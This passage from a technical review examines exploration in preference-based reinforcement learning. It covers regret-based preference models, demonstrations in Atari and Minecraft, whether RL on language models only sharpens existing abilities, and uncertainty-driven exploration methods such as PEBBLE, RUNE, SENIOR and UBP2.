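MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour under its current policy π:

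$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

This explains why people praise a mediocre action while the agent is bad and criticise it later, and why praise fades once the agent has learned. But it doesn't explain why participants punished a dog whose behaviour stayed alright, and so had an advantage of zero. They seem to have compared the dog with ideal behaviour as well as with its own past.

Feedback that favours early progress causes problems for a reward model that keeps old labels. Early in training, a labeller may prefer any clip in which the agent leaves its starting platform. Later, the same movement may waste time, but the early labels still mark it as preferred. Discarding older labels, as Christiano and colleagues do, limits the problem.

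MacGlashan and colleagues propose an alternative, COACH, that has no reward model. In the policy-gradient update, it replaces the term that measures how much better things went than expected with the person's feedback. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. Ibarz and colleagues cite the paper as an argument that people are bad at shaping rewards, but it equally supports the view that people give useful feedback that standard learning algorithms use incorrectly.

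The drawback is that the agent learns only while someone is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues point out that this seems infeasible for Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play.

### What a comparison expresses

The reward model in both preference papers assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call this the partial-return model, because it counts only the part of the return that falls within the clip. They favour a different model, in which people prefer the clip with less regret:

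$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Each term measures how much the agent gave up at that step by not choosing the best action. Under this model, the probability of preferring a clip has the same form as before, with negative regret in place of total reward.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips each last two steps and have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts no preference. One clip shows optimal play and has zero regret. The other has a regret of 4, as when the agent takes two steps directly away from the goal. The regret model predicts a 98% chance that a person prefers the optimal clip, which seems much closer to how people would answer.

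This difference matters for exploration. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a step towards the key and a step away from it both earn zero, so the oracle rates them as equal. A labeller who judges by regret prefers the step towards the key, so the comparison is informative long before the agent earns any points. However, such a labeller has to know roughly what good play looks like, and the contractors in the Atari experiments practised each game for five minutes.

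Knox and colleagues report that in their 2022 work, the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did and learned from fewer labels. The new experiments in their 2023 paper use synthetic preferences generated from regret, so they show what follows if people judge by regret, but not whether people do.

How labellers judge clips may also depend on their instructions. Telling them to judge only what happens in the clip should make them more likely to judge by partial return, but Ibarz and colleagues' labeller still favoured clips that looked like exploration.

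### When an advantage function works as a reward

If people judge by regret but the software fits their answers with the usual partial-return formula, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The agent then treats this approximation as a reward.

If the approximation were perfect, this would be harmless and even helpful. The best action in every situation would score 0 and all others would score less. An agent that maximised the sum of these scores would choose the best action each time, whatever its discount factor. Repeating a loop of actions could not raise the total, because no action would score above 0.

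The advantage is also a case of potential-based shaping. If the potential is V*, the value of a situation under the best possible play, the shaped reward in a game without randomness is

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

Ng and colleagues had already singled out the optimal value function, V*, as a particularly good potential. With it, the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good, without waiting for a distant reward. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard value-based agent learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free preferences than from the true reward.

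Small errors in the learned reward function can cause problems. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the overall level of the reward, so the best action may score +0.1 instead of 0. Without discounting, a loop of such actions then earns unlimited reward, and the agent never finishes the task. If the best action scores −0.1, the agent may end the episode as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

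Knox and colleagues checked this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned values with a greedy one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those, based on whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative and whether the best policy ended the episode.

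They reduced the problem by extending the clips past the end of an episode with a series of zero-reward steps. This moved the best score in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

The Atari experiments hid the ends of games, so adding the same error to every reward would not have changed which policy was best. But an error that makes one room look slightly better than the rest can keep the agent there, which is one way a reward pit could form. The reward model used by Ibarz and colleagues may have made such errors more likely because it received only screen images, whereas an advantage also depends on the action. The model could easily have turned approval of a good choice into a reward for being where the agent made it, much like state training. They also tried giving the model the actions, but this brought no significant improvement.

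Acting greedily avoids these loops. In the corridor, a greedy agent compares +1 for a step forward with 0 for a step back, so it keeps walking and reaches the key. The labels and the reward model have not changed, and the agent escapes only because it does not add up future rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that fine-tuning of chat models already works similarly, because it treats each reply as a separate choice and ignores rewards from later turns.

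An agent that chooses greedily, looking only one step ahead, needs good labels along the whole route. In Montezuma's Revenge, it needs a correct judgement at every ladder and ledge on the way to the key, and if it cannot get past the first trap, nobody can label what lies beyond. Keeping human guidance separate from the reward is one way around this, because the guidance can then steer exploration without changing the goal.

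## Starting from demonstrations or a pretrained model

A recording of a person playing the game can guide exploration by showing a complete route to the reward, so the agent only has to learn to follow it. Random play succeeds about once in 10³³ attempts on the 70-step route in the *Go-Explore* example. An agent that copies each step of the recording correctly with 95% probability succeeds about once in 36 attempts, even if every mistake is fatal.

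Starting from demonstrations also gives the labeller more informative pairs to compare. Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that uniformly random play earns a reward in that game about once in half a million steps. At that rate, a full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would contain less than one informative pair on average. If an agent that imitates a human earned a reward once in 1,000 steps, the same schedule would contain about 330.

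### How the recordings enter the training

Ibarz and colleagues used short recordings. The expert tester's five games of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes in total and the five games of Private Eye about 12 minutes, while a full schedule of labels takes nine hours.

Their learner, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), is a version of DQN that also imitates. Before the agent starts to practise, training goes through four stages:

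1. The agent trains on the recordings alone. The reward model is still untrained at this point, so the agent learns little except imitation.
2. The agent plays, and the labeller compares 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. The reward model trains on these labels.
4. The agent trains on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards that mean something.

After that, the usual loop of practice and labelling begins.

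The imitation comes from an extra term in the learner's loss, which applies only to steps from the recordings:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the action the human took, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. If the agent rates the human's action at 2.0 and the best alternative at 1.7, the loss is 1.7 + 1 − 2.0 = 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the agent rates the human's action at least one point above every alternative. This margin is useful because a recording shows only one action in each situation, and the agent might otherwise overrate the others.

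The margin of 1 is also large. Ibarz and colleagues scaled the predicted reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, so the margin equals 20 standard deviations of a single step's reward. In situations that resemble the recordings, the agent probably departs from what the human did only if doing so leads to a much higher long-term total of learned reward.

The recordings also stay in the replay memory permanently, and the learner samples them with extra priority. A recording of someone collecting a key is therefore still available when the reward model learns that keys are good, whereas the agent's own lucky successes may have been deleted by then.

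In some runs, the recordings trained the reward model as well. The software paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random clip from the recordings and marked the recorded one as better, which added 1,000 labels with no extra human work. Many of these labels are wrong by the oracle's standard, because a person walking between two rooms earns no points in a 1.7-second clip and the pair should be a tie. But the errors all favour the human's route, so they raise the predicted reward along all of it, including in rooms the agent has never reached.

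### What the recordings achieved

The table compares DQfD trained on the true score with DQfD trained on 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Tester's average | True score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |
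| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |

Recordings greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents without them made no progress. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge still scored only 9% of what the tester did, but most of that gap has little to do with the learned reward, since the same learner with the true score reached just 14%. In Hero, the agent trained on the true score scored well above the tester, and the agent trained on the learned reward scored only a third as much as that agent. The reward model therefore seems to be the main limit in Hero once recordings have dealt with the exploration.

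Unusually, the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one in Private Eye. The automatic labels may explain this. The game awards no points for long stretches, whereas a reward model trained to prefer the tester's clips gives the agent some reward all along the route.

An agent with the true score has one advantage in this comparison because it sees every reward, whereas the labelled clips cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's play. When Ibarz and colleagues showed DQfD the score on only 1% of steps, it did very poorly.

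With 20% of the demonstration recordings, typically a single game, performance already improved significantly, and with half of them it was similar to performance with the full set. Recordings also reduced the number of labels needed. In Q*bert, an agent with recordings and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that recordings typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

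The recordings did more than help the agent explore. They also kept it on course where the learned reward was too weak or too inaccurate to do so. In one failed experiment, Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out the margin loss during training, and performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents had already found rewards by then, and the recordings were presumably still in the memory, but the predicted reward was not enough to keep the agents on the recorded route.

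The agents' grasp of the route was also fragile. At one point the black rectangle that hid the score was slightly misplaced, so the recordings didn't quite match the agent's own screens. Scores dropped to zero in the games that depend most on recordings. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent more robust only hurt performance.

### When recordings do harm

In Enduro, where the tester was a weak player, the agent scored 1,200 with recordings and automatic labels, compared with 1,600 without recordings. Phasing out the margin loss helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer would have to know in advance which effect to expect, or tune the strength of imitation for each game.

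The problem is milder in Breakout. Good players tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball behind it, but the tester never did this. So the automatic labels trained the reward model to favor mediocre play, and scores fell.

Demonstrations and preferences can conflict, as they did in Private Eye. Imitation without reinforcement learning did better there than demonstrations combined with preferences. Adding preferences seriously hurt performance unless the demonstrations also supplied preference labels. Because so many comparisons were ties, accidental differences in the predicted reward probably pulled the agent away from a route it could already follow.

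The most basic limit is that somebody must be able to do the task, whereas comparisons only require someone who can judge it.

### Restarting along a recording

Salimans and Chen used a recording of the game to choose where the agent starts, not as behavior for it to imitate. Training begins from a saved position near the end of the recording, where the agent needs only a few good actions to earn the next reward. Once the agent does well from there, the starting position moves back a little, and this continues until the agent plays from the beginning.

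A toy problem called the blind cliff walk illustrates the benefit. The agent stands on a line of N positions and has two actions. One moves it forward, and the other makes it fall and start again. Only the last position gives a reward, and nothing learned in one position helps in another. An agent that starts at the first position and acts randomly needs about 2ᴺ attempts to reach the reward.

Now start the agent one step from the end. It finds the right action after two tries on average. Then start it two steps from the end, where it again has one new action to find, followed by a step it already knows. From k steps away, an attempt takes at most k steps, so if the agent learns from each success at once, the total is at most

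$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} 2k = N(N+1)$$

For N = 20, that is 420 steps compared with about a million attempts, and for N = 70 it is 4,970 steps compared with 10²¹ attempts. Salimans and Chen ran an ordinary policy-gradient learner on the problem and also found quadratic growth with restarts and exponential growth without them. With restarts, as with intermediate rewards, the search times add up instead of multiplying.

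For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers recorded one game with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They were novices and needed the tool to reach 71,500 points. The training program moved the agent's starting point earlier in the recording whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on. After about 50 billion frames, on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, the agent scored 74,500. It collected diamonds that the researchers had missed and used a key that they hadn't known reappears after a while. Training the agent only to imitate the recording would not have rewarded either behavior.

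The result comes from a single run, which used about 250 times as much experience as Ibarz and colleagues' agents had. With sticky actions the average score fell to about 10,000, so the agent depended heavily on the game responding as it had in training. Salimans and Chen could not get the method to work on the full games of Gravitar or Pitfall!. They also had to tune the entropy bonus carefully, because an agent that acts too randomly makes a fatal mistake somewhere in a long game, while too little randomness stops it from discovering anything. Like *Go-Explore*, the method needs a game that can restart from any saved position.

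Both the training and the 20% test used the true score, so this method does not yet solve the exploration problem for learned rewards. It should suit them, though, because if 20% of the clips from a given starting position show the agent reaching a key, then in 32% of random pairs exactly one clip does. Those pairs are informative about the part of the game the agent is currently learning. The 20% test would still have to be replaced with a judgement that doesn't rely on the score.

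### From recordings to pretrained models

A recording of a person playing a game helps a model learn that game. Pretraining extends this approach by training a model to imitate people across a huge collection of recordings, so its default behaviour is already sensible in many situations.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, pretrained an agent on videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key press and mouse movement. They trained a model on these logs to infer actions from video, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. They then trained an agent to imitate the videos and improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Making this tool takes proficient players more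 than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent made one in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while an agent that began with random weights received almost no reward. Because the agent was rewarded at each stage, the experiment shows what pretraining and reward shaping achieve together and is weaker evidence of what pretraining achieves alone.

Language models start from a similar position. Their training text is largely people explaining, arguing and solving problems, so it works as a large set of demonstrations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on answers written by labellers before collecting comparisons. Like Ibarz and colleagues' recordings in Atari, this training meant that the people comparing outputs saw readable attempts at the task from the start.

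Whether such a model can go beyond what it already does is a question about exploration. Most research on this question uses mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the answer instead of a reward model, so a failure to learn cannot come from bad labels.

### What a group of failures teaches

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The update makes an answer more or less probable in proportion to

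$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so a single success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, are the ones most likely to produce such groups.

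If a sampled answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called pass@k.

| Success rate per sample | Group of 16 | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 92.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

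At 1 in 10,000, the model goes through about 625 groups of 16 before one of them teaches it anything.

### Does training only sharpen what is already there?

The best-known sceptical result comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

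Training seemed to concentrate the model on solutions it could already find. In one run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, at least one solution used sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Six training algorithms gave much the same result.

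This roughly matches the prediction in the table. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in their own training runs, so a solution the base model produces once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of these groups of eight. The result shows that reinforcement learning at this scale seldom reaches very rare solutions, but not that more training never would.

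In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the opposite result in an artificial setting where they knew everything the model had been trained on. The model learned to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, and its task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time made the solution too long for the space allowed. The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups and solved none of them, so its average success rate there was very likely below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

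The model first became better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to merge several rules into one step, and these merged steps later became its main method. Sixty percent of the training problems came from the easiest level, and none from the two hardest groups. The model could therefore discover merged steps on easier problems and reuse them on problems that it could not otherwise solve. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits.

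Other evidence on this side is weaker. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that, after training, answered some questions the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails 16 times in a row in 44% of cases, so the base model may have been able to answer many of those questions given more attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective and reports higher pass@k than the base model in most of its tests, even at large k. On a set of competition problems, the model trained with the new objective solved three that neither the base model nor the GRPO-trained model solved, which is suggestive, but three is a very small number.

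### Counting successes before training

The two sides are easier to reconcile if we consider how often the behaviour is likely to succeed during a run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models in text puzzles. A key normally opens a chest but sometimes jams, and occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the pretraining text themselves, so they controlled how often it showed someone switching in time.

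When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the rare switch even rarer because the key still worked most of the time and earned rewards.

The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training, predicted success. A run had a 10% chance of learning with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. Whether a behaviour is too rare to learn therefore depends on the budget. No run had learned one of the switches, but 15 of 20 runs succeeded after the researchers multiplied the budget by four or eight.

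Dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups made runs less likely to learn the switch. Nine of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. Showing the same problems repeatedly helped, because each repeat is another chance to succeed.

If the threshold of 35 applied to a behaviour with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a run would need about 350,000 samples, or 22,000 groups of 16. There is no reason to expect the exact number to carry over, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' largest model had 85 million parameters, and changes to the learning rate or the optimiser doubled or tripled the threshold. The count of successes also has to include every situation that teaches the same skill. In one run, the model learned to switch when it met a type of obstacle where it had never tried switching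 during training, because it had learned the general habit elsewhere. Something similar probably happened in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, where counting successes on only the hardest problems would have predicted failure.

### Theory: saving labels is easier than saving samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove what a base model must provide in a simplified setting. They measure its coverage by

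$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π* the best policy and π_ref the base model. This is much like the coverage ratio for labelled data, with the base model in place of the data. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000, C is at least 5,000.

Their setting penalises the trained model for moving away from the base model, with a weight β. For rewards of at most R, any algorithm that works by sampling from the models then needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to

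$$\min\big(C,\; e^{R/\beta}\big)$$

The second term matters when the penalty is so strong that even the best policy has to stay close to the base model.

An algorithm that learns only from the answers it happens to produce must ask for about as many rewards as it draws samples, but one that deliberately seeks out informative answers can ask for far fewer, however poor the coverage. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs few rewards and also keeps the number of samples manageable when coverage is good. They say it extends readily to comparisons between two answers. This is encouraging for reward learning because human judgements cost much more than samples. But the proofs assume a simple class of policies, in which only the last layer of a network learns, and the algorithm still needs a lot of computation when coverage is poor.

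*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the kind of training common in practice. If the base model is hardly better than random guessing at producing a particular answer, training may need exponentially many updates to make that answer likely.

### Showing a language model the way

Demonstrations also help here, as they did in Atari. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning.

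*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a case where the model could supply its own demonstrations. In a set of physics problems, the base model never solved certain types in 64 samples. For seven of eight types, reinforcement learning drew about 8,500 samples each without a single success, so it had nothing to reinforce. The researchers then stated the right formula in the problem, collected the model's solutions, and trained it on those solutions paired with the original problem. This raised accuracy by 33 percentage points (confidence interval 21 to 46). *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise found that, in synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some complete solutions, and that knowing each separate step was not enough. Training that created complete solutions made large gains possible afterwards.

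Cai and colleagues tried to use as few demonstrations as possible. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability, chose 20 of them, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions before applying GRPO. They repeated this for three rounds with five models. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

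The gains were uneven. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone did better on two of the three test sets. The teacher's solutions also make it hard to credit reinforcement learning with the new abilities, because the teacher could already solve the problems, just as the game tester could already play Montezuma's Revenge.

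## Exploring in order to learn what the human wants

When nobody can demonstrate a task, an agent can explore more effectively than at random by looking for behaviour that would make the labeller's next answer informative.

### Choosing among clips the agent has already produced

The simplest approach is to choose more carefully which clips to show the human, without changing how the agent behaves. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. If one model gives the first clip a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 20%, the human's label will contradict at least one of them, so it should be informative. However, choosing pairs this way sometimes hurt performance, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it.

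One reason is that selection can only choose from clips the agent has already produced. When one clip in 1,000 contains a reward, about 14 of 6,800 random pairs are informative. If the software draws ten candidates for every pair it shows, the 68,000 candidates include about 136 informative pairs, so even a perfect selection rule can show the human at most about ten times as many informative pairs. And if the agent has never reached the key, none of the candidates shows it doing so.

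In practice, rules for choosing clips are far from perfect. Reward models that have never trained on a clip with a key will not necessarily disagree about one, and three networks trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. Disagreement can also be high for clips that are hard to judge. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, point out that such rules may pick clips in which a robot hardly moves, which provide little information about the task and are easy to mislabel.

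Selecting which pairs to ask about does help in some tasks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared random selection with two rules based on uncertainty. One picked pairs on which reward models disagreed, and the other picked pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Both rules beat random selection when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, but neither did on two simpler robots.

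### Exploring before the first question

The first batch of labels is usually the least useful, because an untrained policy produces jerky, repetitive behaviour that is hard to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore before anyone labels anything. During this phase, its only reward for reaching a state s is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state to s in the replay memory. A state at distance 1 from that neighbour earns 0 and one at distance 0.1 earns −2.3, so the agent does better by leaving regions that it has visited often.

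After about 10,000 steps, this reward ends and the usual loop of labelling and practice begins, with more varied clips. The learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps a replay memory. The software rescores this memory with the current reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did, so the agent can continue learning from its early exploration.

With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, which works like the synthetic oracle, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. It also matched SAC in six tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Lee and colleagues also tested their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, which used PPO. Even with up to 2,100 labels, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward in the walking and running tasks.

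Much of that gap may come from the learner. On the four-legged robot, rescoring the memory alone gave a large improvement, and adding the exploration phase then improved learning speed and final performance. The clearest evidence that exploration helps is that adding the same phase to the PPO version improved results on two of the three walking and running robots.

Lee and colleagues also provided labels themselves. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Nobody measured the quality of the two backflips on a common scale, so these numbers only roughly indicate how many labels the method saves.

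Such a short phase would probably not be enough in Montezuma's Revenge, where 10,000 steps are about 11 minutes of play. Bellemare and colleagues' agent took about 12.5 million steps to see 15 rooms, even with a novelty bonus and the true score. Distances between states are also harder to interpret when the states are screen images than when they are short lists of a robot's positions and speeds.

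### Seeking states on which the reward models disagree

PEBBLE stops exploring deliberately once labelling starts. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring with a method called RUNE. They use the same disagreement that Christiano and colleagues used to pick clips, but they add it to the agent's reward:

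$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here r̂_mean and r̂_std are the mean and standard deviation of three reward models' predictions. The agent therefore seeks behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the labels so far, and clips of that behaviour can then go to the labeller.

Suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 for some action. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The exploration bonus is β₀ times the standard deviation, so with β₀ at 0.05, the value Liang and colleagues used, the mean plus the bonus is 0.314. That is slightly more than the total for an action that all three models rate at 0.31. Since predictions lie between −1 and 1, the bonus can affect little more than the choice between actions with similar predicted rewards. It also shrinks during training,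 halving about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps at the three decay rates Liang and colleagues tried.

They tested RUNE with a scripted teacher on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles doors, drawers and other objects. The table shows final success rates at the smaller of two label budgets, averaged over five runs. Every row used PEBBLE as the learner except the last, which used a PPO-based method.

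| Task | Labels | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but some are based on very few runs. In Door Close, the success rate without the bonus was 80%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs that always succeed and one that always fails would give these figures, so a single bad run may explain the whole difference. With twice as many labels, the success rate reached 100% both with and without the bonus.

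Ordinary novelty bonuses also sped up PEBBLE's learning in these tasks, but less than RUNE did, probably because a novelty bonus sends the agent to anything unfamiliar, including states whose value is already clear from the labels. Liang and colleagues also found that in Door Open, the reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true reward.

With RUNE, the agent can still collect the bonus only in states it reaches. The reward models may not disagree along the way to a key that no clip has shown, so the bonus may not lead the agent to it.

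### Returning to places that interest the labeller

Ni and colleagues argue that high uncertainty is a poor guide to which states are relevant to the task. They recorded where the robot arm went while it learned to lock a door. With RUNE, the arm did not go to the lock especially often, whereas with their method, SENIOR, it concentrated on the area around the lock within 200,000 steps.

SENIOR changes both the choice of clips and the exploration. To choose clips, it first keeps the 30% of candidate pairs in which the gripper moves around most. From these it picks pairs whose two movements point in different directions, because people can compare these more easily.

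For exploration, it estimates how densely each gripper position p occurs in the preference data and in the agent's recent experience, and takes the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{\hat f_{\text{experience}}(p)}$$

A position with a density of 0.2 in the preference data and 0.05 in experience has a ratio of 4. If the agent keeps visiting it until its density in experience reaches 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.5. The software rescales the ratio to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the predicted reward with a weight that shrinks over time, as in RUNE.

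Ni and colleagues tested six Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher, using 250 labels in four tasks and 1,000 in the other two. After a million steps, PEBBLE averaged 53% success, RUNE 60%, and SENIOR built on PEBBLE 86%. They also built SENIOR on Meta-Reward-Net, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the learner's value estimates fit the preferences. Meta-Reward-Net averaged 54% alone and 97% with SENIOR. In the door-locking task, SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Each half of SENIOR improved on Meta-Reward-Net by itself, and the two together learned fastest.

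The method is sensitive to labelling errors. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, performance with their selection rule dropped sharply in both tasks they tested. Ibarz and colleagues' human labellers sometimes made mistakes that often.

They also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 20 attempts per task. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of attempts and closed a box in 60%, while the best of the other methods reached 55% and 35%. All the learning happened in simulation, so these trials test how well the policies transfer to a real robot but don't test whether people can guide them.

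SENIOR's bonus draws the agent back to promising places that already appear in labelled clips, but not to places it has never been. This weakness would matter in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. If no labelled clip shows the agent near the key, the density of preference data there is close to zero, and so is the bonus.

### Planning towards what is unknown

An agent with a model of its environment can look for informative behaviour before acting. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies each of a reward model, a dynamics model that predicts the next state, and a value function. At every step, the agent imagines many action sequences and looks for the one with the highest

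$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat Q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

The terms with hats are average predictions of reward and long-term value. Each σ measures the uncertainty across the copies about the reward (r), the dynamics (d) or the value (q), and the λs weight that uncertainty. The agent carries out only the first action and then plans again. Once it has used up its label budget, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

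This rule is optimistic because it treats an uncertain outcome as if it might turn out well. The agent either finds something valuable or gains experience that reduces the uncertainty and makes the plan less attractive. The choice of clips follows the same principle, favouring pairs whose predicted reward is both high and highly uncertain.

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE on ten Meta-World tasks for a million steps, using a scripted teacher and label budgets common in earlier work. They averaged success over the whole of training, so that faster learning counts as well as the final result. Overall, UBP2 scored 76.1%, Meta-Reward-Net 61.6% and RUNE 60.8%. UBP2 scored 77.7% on opening a drawer, where RUNE scored 35.9%, but RUNE did slightly better on pressing a coffee machine's button. UBP2 averaged only 29.9% on the hardest task, hammering a nail.

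They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average success over training |
|---|---|
| Complete UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty in the plan | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without optimistic choice of clips | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

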